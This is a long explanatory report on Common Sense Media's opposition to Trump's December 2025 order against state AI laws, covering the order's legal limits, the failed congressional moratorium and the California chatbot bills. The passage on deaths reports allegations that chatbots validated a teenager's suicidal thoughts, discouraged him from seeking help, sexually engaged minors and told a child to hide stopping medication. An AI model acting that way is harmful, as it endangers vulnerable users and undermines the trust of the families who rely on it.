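# Common Sense Media's opposition to Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws

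## What the order does and how it came about

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to oppose state artificial intelligence (AI) laws through lawsuits, conditions on grants and a proposed federal statute. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents and campaigns for children's safety online, condemned the order the same day. Its founder and chief executive, Jim Steyer, had opposed earlier attempts in Congress to suspend such laws, and the group had joined 21 others six days earlier in asking Trump not to sign the order. Common Sense Media and the administration disagree mainly about whether the order endangers state laws that protect children from AI.

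### Why an executive order cannot void a state law

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, but "federal law" here means the Constitution itself, a statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes an agency to make. Congress can state in an act that it displaces state law (express preemption), or a court can find that a state law conflicts with a federal one or obstructs its purpose (implied preemption). Either way, Congress must have acted first, as the Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains. Courts have often required a clear statement from Congress before letting an agency displace state law in a field that states traditionally govern.

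An executive order is an instruction from the President to the officials who work under him. It can tell them how to use the powers they have, but it cannot give them new ones. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the legal think tank LawAI, notes that Trump's order does not purport to preempt state law. A company doing business in California had the same obligations under state law on 12 December as it had on 10 December, before the order.

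*President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), by the corporate law firm Gibson Dunn, says the agencies' efforts under their existing powers are "unlikely to find a legal basis for broad preemption". It advises businesses to plan to keep complying with state AI laws.

### Two failures in Congress

Congress had twice declined to write the order's aim into law. On 14 May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29 to 24, along party lines, to advance a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium. With limited exceptions, it would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems during that time, according to the National Law Review's *US House of Representatives Advance Unprecedented 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. The full House passed the bill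 on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Late edits had added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

The Senate version, led by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, added a financial threat that states enforcing AI laws would risk losing federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the proposal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried to save it with a five-year version that spared some laws protecting children or limiting deepfakes, according to News From The States' *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise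 and sponsored an amendment with Democrat Maria Cantwell to strike the moratorium.

The Senate adopted that amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Cruz therefore voted to strike his own measure, so the margin probably exaggerates how many senators objected to preemption itself.

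House Republican leaders made a second attempt in November, when they looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as obligatory. Trump backed them in a social media post demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, led the push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a federal standard that would override state laws. Members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted, and on 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*).

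On 19 November, while the defence bill was still pending, the White House circulated an alternative, a six-page draft order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", which soon leaked. According to Hendrix (2025) in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, the draft already contained the task force, the list of disfavoured laws and the threat to broadband funds. Trump signed a version with nearly the same substance three weeks later.

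Bullock compared the draft with the final order and found that the changes were mostly in tone. The final order left out the draft's attack on SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety protocols. It also left out a passage dismissing catastrophic risk from AI as speculation. Child safety, which the draft had not mentioned, appeared in two places.

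### Lawsuits against states (section 3)

The signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has nine sections, six of which assign tasks to agencies or officials. Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with federal policy. The Justice Department created it on 9 January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). That policy, stated in one sentence in section 2, is to sustain American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. To have a court strike down a state law, the Task Force must show that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute or regulation, since conflict with the order's policy is not enough.

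Trump's first constitutional argument in section 3 is that some state laws "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce". This argument rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. Under the doctrine, a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law.

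Two Supreme Court cases show how far that limit goes. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) the Court struck down an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. It held that even a law without discriminatory intent fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Court rejected a challenge to a California animal-welfare law that had large effects on pork producers elsewhere. Bullock reads the majority opinion to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it purposely favours in-state businesses over out-of-state ones.

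Andreessen Horowitz argued against state AI laws in September 2025, relying on *Pike* to claim that the laws impose heavy costs on a national industry and are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock answers that such a forecast is a policy judgment, which under *Ross* belongs to voters and legislators, and that the Court in *Pike* singled out safety laws as a field where local regulation had long been familiar. He does not rule out a win for the Task Force, since a state that imposed duties on out-of-state developers and exempted its own would probably lose.

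The Harvard Law Review essay also argues from changes in technology. In an early internet case, *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers couldn't tell which users were New Yorkers, so one state's rule governed the whole country. Platforms can now locate users and switch features on or off state by state. The Supreme Court took account of how the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). But *Paxton* was a free-speech case, and extending it to the Commerce Clause is the essay's own inference. The inference also suits some laws better than others, because a company can turn on an age check for one state's users more easily than it can train or test a model differently for California and Ohio.

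Section 3 also invites suits on the ground that existing federal regulations preempt a state law, but few federal regulations on AI exist. Companies with a good preemption claim could have brought it themselves, but in December 2025 Bullock knew of no such suit against the best-known state laws.

### The list of onerous laws (section 4)

Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identifies "onerous" ones. The department missed the deadline of 11 March 2026. The order does not define "onerous" beyond conflict with its one-sentence policy, but the list must include laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The day after the signing, Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration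 Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, expected the list to include the broad statutes of Colorado and California. They were unsure whether it would also include scores of narrower laws on matters such as chatbot disclosures and deepfakes.

The department needs little legal authority to publish an opinion, and the opinion changes nobody's duties. But other sections of the order depend on the list. The department can use it to refer a law to the Task Force, it determines which states lose broadband money under section 5, and its publication starts the time limit in section 6.

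### Broadband money and other grants (section 5)

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. In 2025 the administration rewrote the programme's rules to favour the cheapest technology, and states then planned to spend far less than the full amount on building networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) puts the remainder, which officials call non-deployment funds, at about $20 billion, and Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion. Section 5(a) of the order applies only to this remainder, making states with a law on the Commerce list ineligible for it "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

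The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the order, acknowledges in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the section does not cover the money for the networks themselves. It still advised caution because 24 states and territories were awaiting final approval of their building plans in December 2025, and the Secretary of Commerce both oversees those approvals and writes the list.

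The department can lawfully attach such a condition only if Congress has authorised it, it relates to the purpose of the programme, and it is clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting. Trump tries to meet the second requirement by having the department explain how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens broadband construction. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since requiring AI companies to publish safety information doesn't stop anyone building a network. A November 2025 ruling also favours the states. A federal court in Rhode Island threw out conditions that the Transportation Department had put on its grants to make states help enforce immigration law. The court held that the Transportation Department had exceeded its powers under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

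States would have a harder time challenging the withholding of BEAD money. The 2021 statute exempts decisions under the programme from the general law on arbitrary agency action, and it lets courts overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might still argue that the department had acted outside the statute altogether, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock says "no one knows for sure" whether the withholding would survive a legal challenge.

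Section 5(b) extends the idea to the rest of the government. Agencies must review their discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government sends to state and local governments each year. They must decide whether they can require a state not to pass a conflicting AI law or, if it already has one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant runs. The answer for each grant will depend on how much discretion Congress gave the agency. The section sets no deadline.

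Bullock considers section 5 the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation, whatever the courts eventually decide. A lawsuit over withheld funds could take years, and a legislature may drop a bill rather than wait. The pressure would be greater on smaller conservative states with large rural populations, which need the money, than on California and New York, which can afford to forgo it. Some conservative states also regulate AI. Utah and Texas were two of the four states that had laws setting AI rules across the private sector when Trump signed the order, according to Bedayn (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*.

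### A federal disclosure standard (section 6)

Within 90 days of the Commerce Department's list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The likely targets are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar transparency law. An agency's rules can displace state law only where Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The Communications Act gives the FCC power over telecommunications services, which do not include AI models.

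The commission has tried to stretch that statute before, often without success, and the courts have since become stricter. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and under the "major questions" doctrine they expect clear words from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political significance. Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock quotes, firmly supports preemption but called trying to achieve it this way "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

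### The statement on "truthful outputs" (section 7)

The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices, preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". Trump mainly had in mind a Colorado act against algorithmic discrimination, which he criticises in section 1. He argues that developers afraid of liability for unequal results will alter accurate answers to make the results more equal, which deceives users who expect accuracy. Because federal law forbids deception, he reasons, it overrides a state law that requires deception.

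Each step can be disputed. The original Colorado act prohibited only "unlawful" differential treatment and did not require developers to make a model produce falsehoods. A company that discloses how it has adjusted its model is not deceiving anyone. Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

In July 2026 the FTC nonetheless proposed a statement along these lines, describing a law like Colorado's, which had by then been revised, as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The International Center for Law & Economics commented that the established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act". Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) lays out a better argument for the commission. Under this argument, a state law can be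 preempted because it obstructs a federal law's purpose, even if a company could obey both, and pressure to avoid unequal results may lead developers to alter outputs in ways they cannot easily disclose. No court had tested the theory when the firm wrote. A policy statement does not displace state law by itself, though a company fighting a state in court could cite it.

### A bill for Congress (section 8)

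The last measure is the only one that could preempt state AI laws across the board, and it depends entirely on Congress. Sacks and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, were to draft a recommendation for a uniform federal framework that overrides conflicting state laws. The recommendation has no legal effect until both chambers pass it, and Bullock thought by far the most likely outcome was that they would not pass it.

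The child-safety exemption is in section 8(b)(i). Under it, the recommendation may not ask Congress to override a state AI law that is "otherwise lawful" and deals with "child safety protections", data centres and computing infrastructure, a state government's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined".

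## Common Sense Media's case against the order

### Steyer's statement of 11 December

On the day Trump signed the order, Jim Steyer called it "an outrageous betrayal of the states" in Common Sense Media's *Comment on Executive Order, “Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025). He said the states had worked to protect their residents while Congress stalled. The number of state laws supports that claim. In 2025 every state introduced AI bills and 38 adopted about 100 laws, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025). Congress had done much less, though it did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act that year, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones.

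Steyer also argued that many strong federal consumer protections, such as seatbelt requirements and smoking bans, began as state laws, and that AI should be no different. His examples fit that history only loosely. Federal rules require carmakers to install seatbelts, but state law still determines whether people must wear them, and most bans on smoking in restaurants and workplaces are also state law. The examples show states regulating for decades alongside Congress or without it, which arguably supports his conclusion better than his claim that state protections became federal ones.

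He accused the White House of "holding critical broadband funding hostage". The order doesn't affect the money for the broadband networks themselves, so "critical" is too strong. "Hostage" is harsh but fair, since a state could lose other broadband funds over an unrelated AI law.

Steyer also said the order strips states of their constitutional rights and "erases the progress they are making". The order could not do that by itself. His earlier statement that the White House had "attempted to hobble" the states was more accurate.

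He said Trump acted "just to curry favor with industry". Part of the industry was pleased. KQED quoted Collin McCune, who runs government affairs for Andreessen Horowitz, as saying that the President had created "space for builders to focus on innovation". McCune's reaction is good evidence that some in the industry expected to benefit, but weaker evidence that Trump signed the order to please them.

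Although Common Sense Media is a children's organisation, Steyer said little about children. He referred to "families", "residents" and "Americans", and did not mention the child-safety exemption.

### The argument about children

Common Sense Media had made its case about children six days earlier in the December 5 letter, which appears in full in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It’s Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). The signers granted that a patchwork of state laws could inhibit innovation. But states had already passed some basic protections, and Congress had not passed strong federal ones. If the federal government disabled the state laws before Congress acted, the signers wrote, "there will be a gap in accountability and American children will suffer".

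The signers asked Trump to work with Congress on a federal child-safety standard through an ordinary bill, and pointed out that he had himself suggested a separate bill on social media. They also asked that the standard leave states free to legislate on future threats, so a federal law that closed the gap but blocked new state laws would not have satisfied them.

The argument works only if the order would disable state laws that protect children. The groups wrote before Trump added the child-safety exemption. Steyer could have argued that the exemption limits only the bill proposed to Congress, but he did not do so in his statement.

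### From the moratorium to a federal floor

He had rejected an exception for children's laws before. On 12 May 2025, while a House committee was considering the ten-year moratorium, he warned in Common Sense Media's *Statement on House Reconciliation Bill Banning State AI Regulation for 10 Years* (2025) that the moratorium would stop states from acting on deepfakes, AI companions and "risks we haven't even imagined yet". In June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, allowed the moratorium to stay in the bill. Common Sense Media (2025) called it "unconscionable" to benefit big technology companies by stopping states from protecting children.

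Steyer also opposed the compromise by Senators Blackburn and Cruz, despite its exception for some children's laws. In a 30 June statement, Common Sense Media (2025) complained that the senators had developed the text "without our input" and said they intended it to roll back the states' progress on social media and AI. Steyer noted that he had worked with both senators for years on children's online safety. He did not explain why their exception would fail to protect the laws it named, and his December argument has the same gap.

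On 20 March 2026, after the White House published its recommendations for a federal AI law, Steyer set out what he would accept. According to Common Sense Media's *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI* (2026), Congress "can set the floor", a national minimum, while states stay free to build on it or pass new laws. He argued for this because AI changes quickly and states move "far more quickly than Congress".

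The March position goes further than December's gap argument, under which a strong federal law might have made preemption tolerable. It would let states keep their power even under a good federal law, because the next danger may arrive before Congress acts again. But a federal floor does little for companies that complain of a patchwork, since they would still face rules that differ by state, all of them above the federal minimum.

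### The claim about deaths

Steyer's most serious charge in the December statement was that the industry's race for engagement "already has a body count" and that the administration was "content to let it grow". He named no cases. Earlier, when the California Senate passed a chatbot bill that Common Sense Media backed, the group had said that at least two teenagers had died by suicide "related to" their use of AI for companionship.

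The claim rests on lawsuits against Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *SB 1119* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several. Juliana Peralta, aged 13, died in Colorado in November 2023 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. Her family alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her to isolate herself and engaged her in sexual conversations. Adam Raine, aged 16, died in California in April 2025. His family alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and advised him on methods. The analysis also describes the death of a 17-year-old in Georgia in June 2025 and mentions a suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, another Character.AI user. By March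 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group.

In July 2026 the committee still described its list as cases in which a chatbot "has been alleged to be a contributing factor". The word "alleged" applies both to what the chatbot wrote and to whether it caused the death. The Raine complaint quotes long passages of the boy's conversations with ChatGPT. Such logs are strong evidence of what the system wrote to him, but much weaker evidence that he would have lived without it, which the phrase "body count" implies.

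Both companies changed their products after the suits. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, and OpenAI announced that parents could link their accounts to their children's and be notified when the system detects acute distress. These changes suggest that the products needed more safeguards, though neither is an admission of fault.

Evidence also came from outside the lawsuits. On 9 December 2025, two days before the order, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Character.AI's parent company and other developers about their chatbots' conversations with children. The committee reproduces a list of parents' reports from that letter. In one, a chatbot posing as a 21-year-old tried to persuade a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In another, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental health medication and explained how to hide this from the parents. These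 are reports rather than findings, but they were relayed by the officials Steyer had in mind when he said that families "need every cop on the beat".

Steyer has a harder time connecting the deaths to the order. Peralta and Raine died before California's first companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026, so their cases are not evidence that such a law saves lives. The order also doesn't stop families from suing for wrongful death. Steyer needed to show that states would pass laws strong enough to prevent later deaths, and that the order would deter them from doing so. The first claim is plausible given what the suits allege, though nobody had yet had time to test it.

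### What its surveys found

Common Sense Media's best-known figure on young people's use of these products is that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion at least once. It comes from a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, carried out in April and May 2025. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* also reports that over half used one at least a few times a month. About a third of users had chosen to discuss something serious with an AI companion instead of a person, and about a third had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did.

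The 72% figure depends on how the survey defined AI companions. Robb's *AI Companions Presentation* reproduces the wording that the teenagers saw, which told them to leave out homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions but counted chatting "about your day, interests, or anything on your mind". A teenager who had once talked to ChatGPT about a bad day could reasonably answer yes, so the figure does not measure how many use dedicated services such as Character.AI or Replika. The Assembly committee, relying on a report by Minnesota's attorney general, estimates that only roughly half of teenagers use companion chatbots and that 11% do so daily.

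Common Sense Media relied on its own product tests as evidence of the risks. Its survey report (Common Sense Media, 2025) summarises a review of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, which readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice, including in one case a recipe for napalm. The organisation concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Tests like these show what a product can produce when someone probes it, but not how often children encounter such material in ordinary use.

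Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) addresses that question more directly. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 online between 18 and 26 March 2026, reaching them through parents on its standing panel. Of the children surveyed, 86% had used AI in some form and 67% had used a chatbot. Among the chatbot users, 17% said that one had shown or told them something that "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of those children had told a trusted adult the last time it happened.

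The survey had no question specifically about companion apps, so its results can't update the 72%. The closest question was whether children had used AI to discuss their feelings or personal problems. Of those who used AI, 37% had, as had 48% of AI users aged 16 and 17. But when the researchers asked all the children whom they would turn to first with such a problem, only 5% chose a chatbot, while 56% chose a trusted adult and 32% a friend. Most children who talk to AI about their feelings seem to talk to people about them too.

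Children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 are a smaller group that looks more vulnerable, and 16% of them would go to a chatbot first. Among daily AI users, 54% feel lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use AI less than monthly or never. Common Sense Media says one survey cannot determine whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI. There is also some evidence that chatbots help. Among lonely children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 48% said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support.

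### The California bills

Common Sense Media had its own legislation to protect. It sponsored AB 1064, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. An outside group that sponsors a bill in California usually promotes it and helps to draft it. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions with them.

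Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill in October 2025. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had argued that the bill threatened students' access to useful learning tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign".

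Newsom signed a milder bill instead, SB 243. It requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Steyer said it offered "minimal protections" and called it "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

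Two months later he accused Trump of erasing the states' progress. In his own state, most of the progress on chatbots was the law he had just dismissed. The order also threatened his group's chance to pass a stronger law, which mattered more to the group than the existing one.

### The alliance with OpenAI

A week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI prepared a rival measure, which CalMatters' *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026) says largely restated existing law. The two organizations had previously worked together on AI guides for families, but OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064.

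On 9 January 2026, less than a month after Steyer had condemned "tech industry handouts", they merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text itself. The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits, give parents controls, and prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence or simulating romance with children. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children. The published list of terms did not include AB 1064's central rule, the ban on offering children a chatbot capable of the worst harms. Steyer made the deal because he did not want to confuse voters with competing measures, and he promised to "pursue every avenue, from the legislature to the ballot".

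Many of Steyer's usual allies objected to the ballot measure. In a letter to lawmakers, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California argued that the measure defined "severe harms" so narrowly that it left out emotional distress, and that it would exempt AI companies from stronger laws already in force. John Bennett of CITED also complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone. Common Sense Media did not directly answer these points, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, but said the measure would be the "strongest, most comprehensive youth AI safety law in the country".

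Bennett's objection about later amendments is the most awkward for Steyer, because he had attacked the federal moratorium for restricting legislators in a similar way. Once voters had approved the measure, the legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote to change it, even if new dangers appeared within a year or two. The cases differ, since a two-thirds vote is possible and California's own voters would have imposed the limit, but both raise the concern that legislators couldn't keep up with fast-changing technology.

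The campaign's funding also drew criticism. OpenAI pledged $10 million, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, and several groups that supported the campaign reportedly did not know the company was funding it. Decrypt reported that more than two dozen organisations asked OpenAI in March to withdraw the measure. One was Encode AI, which had signed the December 5 letter with Common Sense Media.

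OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort. On 26 March Steyer endorsed a new chatbot bill by Bauer-Kahan, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla. The bill built on the ballot measure's framework, according to the Assembly committee. By July it also met two of the critics' main objections by covering severe psychological harm and letting injured children, or parents on their behalf, sue for damages. The legislature passed it as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed limits on teenagers' interactions with chatbots, as MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports.

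He signed AB 1709, which Common Sense Media had sponsored, the same day. The bill bars social media platforms from giving users under 16 personalised feeds, autoplay and similar features from January 2027. Nine months after the order, Steyer was still treating state law as the way to a national rule. "Every legislator in every statehouse should be putting this bill into motion," he said in a statement from Common Sense Media.

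### Money from AI companies

In May 2026 the organisation opened a Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products and publish the results. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and private philanthropists. CNN put its starting budget at $20 million a year. In *We're crash-testing AI*, Common Sense Media acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests, and says the institute keeps full editorial control over its findings. A conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees of funders from its advisory board.

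Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Anthropic's chatbot Claude "moderate risk", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. It published critical assessments of both products before it announced the institute, so its past record cannot settle how it will treat companies that now help fund the institute. Preemption is a better test, because OpenAI had argued for a federal standard that overrides state laws, and Steyer publicly rejected that idea ten weeks after Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced their joint measure.

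## The wider coalition against the order

Common Sense Media's allies against the order ranged from conservative family groups to House Democrats, though most acted separately. Two joint letters opposed the order before Trump signed it. Afterward, opponents mostly issued their own statements. The statements overlap a good deal, but that is not evidence of coordination.

### Child-safety and family groups

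The 22 groups that signed the December 5 letter called themselves "a coalition of child safety advocates". Several are conservative, including the Center for Arizona Policy, Kansas Family Voice and the Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation that promotes marriage and family life. The signatories also include Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children; Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws; the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which opposes pornography and sexual abuse; and the advocacy arm of the American Psychological Association.

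Some of the groups had worked together for months. In May 2025 Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led 77 organisations in a letter to congressional leaders against the ten-year moratorium, according to Common Sense Media (2025). All four also signed the December letter. It had fewer signers, probably because the White House draft was only about two weeks old and the letter represented only child-safety advocates, rather than because support had shrunk.

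The signers shared the concern that children would lose state protections before Congress had passed federal ones. When the Institute for Family Studies published the letter, it added that the order would "cut millions of American voters out of the democratic process". The institute was defending the laws of Republican states as well as Democratic ones. Its *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* had warned that the moratorium would block a Utah law against mental health chatbots soliciting users with advertisements.

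### Consumer, civil rights and technology groups

For other groups, children were one concern among several. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also raised algorithmic price-setting, fraud, discrimination and job loss. In the group's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), Pat Garofalo acknowledged that an order "can't wipe out enacted state laws" but called this one an attempt to "intimidate and blackmail states through litigation and funding threats". His language is heated, but it accurately describes how the order works.

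In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025), Ben Winters objected to the use of an executive order, which he called a "last-ditch effort to prop up Big Tech" after attempts in Congress had failed. This objection is about democratic legitimacy more than law, because a defeat in Congress doesn't stop a President from using powers he already has.

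Shatorah Roberson of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law objected on legal grounds, telling Bedayn that the President "can't just preempt state laws without going through the democratic process". She was right about the law, but the President does not claim to do that in the order. Issue One, a political reform group, and ParentsTogether Action, a parents' group, went further and called the order a moratorium, although it suspends no state law.

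The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises manipulative product design, came closest to the December 5 letter. *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* argued that the order would create "a vacuum for accountability" because no national framework was ready to replace state laws. It cited the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine. But the state laws remained in force, so the order would create such a vacuum only if states gave in to pressure or lost in court.

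### State officials of both parties

On 25 November 2025, 36 attorneys general, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, also jointly urged congressional leaders, rather than Trump, to reject a moratorium on state AI laws. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, they argued that broad preemption would stop states from responding quickly to new risks. Their examples of useful state laws included rules on deepfakes, spam calls and rent-setting algorithms.

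Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, did not sign that letter but wrote separately to congressional leaders, warning that his state would sue if Trump signed the order. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, made a similar threat after the signing. "We will see them in court," he said in Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Martin Looney, the Democratic leader of Connecticut's Senate, said his state would press ahead with broad AI regulation.

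Some of the most persistent critics among governors were Republicans. Three days before the signing, Ron DeSantis of Florida wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", the Washington Examiner reported. He accepted that Congress could preempt state law, but complained that it had offered no coherent rules. At the time, he was promoting an AI "bill of rights" for Florida with parental controls and data privacy rules.

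On the day of the signing, Governor Spencer Cox of Utah said he preferred an alternative order that did not bar state laws, because states "must help protect children and families" (Michigan Public, 2025). *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (Woodhouse, Birnbaum and Lowenkron, 2025) also names Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas among the Republican governors at odds with Trump. Seventeen Republican governors had signed a joint letter against the moratorium in June, but Cox and Sanders spoke individually in December.

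Gavin Newsom called the order a "con job", according to E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI*. Truthout's *Why Are Dem Governors Staying Silent About Trump's Attack on State AI* described other Democratic governors as "relatively muted".

### Members of Congress

The other joint letter against the order came from 81 House Democrats, led by Doris Matsui of California. They wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 26 November, a week after the draft began to circulate. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), opposed the defence-bill moratorium and the planned order. The signers objected in particular to using broadband money, which Congress had already appropriated, to extract "unrelated state concessions about AI regulation".

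After the signing, Senate Democrats proposed two ways of stopping the order. Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill on 17 December to bar the administration from using federal funds to carry it out. Nine Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders cosponsored the bill, according to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025).

In his office's *Schatz Statement on Trump Order Banning States From Regulating AI*, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii promised a full repeal "in the coming days", but his bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, did not appear until March 2026. Maui Now lists five Senate cosponsors, all Democrats. Donald Beyer of Virginia introduced the House version, which went to the Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees. Even if both chambers had passed a repeal, Trump could have vetoed it.

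Bipartisan resistance to preemption in Congress did not become a bipartisan campaign to repeal the order. Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri called preemption "a terrible provision", but he was talking about the defence bill. Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who had helped defeat the Senate moratorium, responded to the order by offering to help Trump draft the federal framework.

### The polls opponents cited

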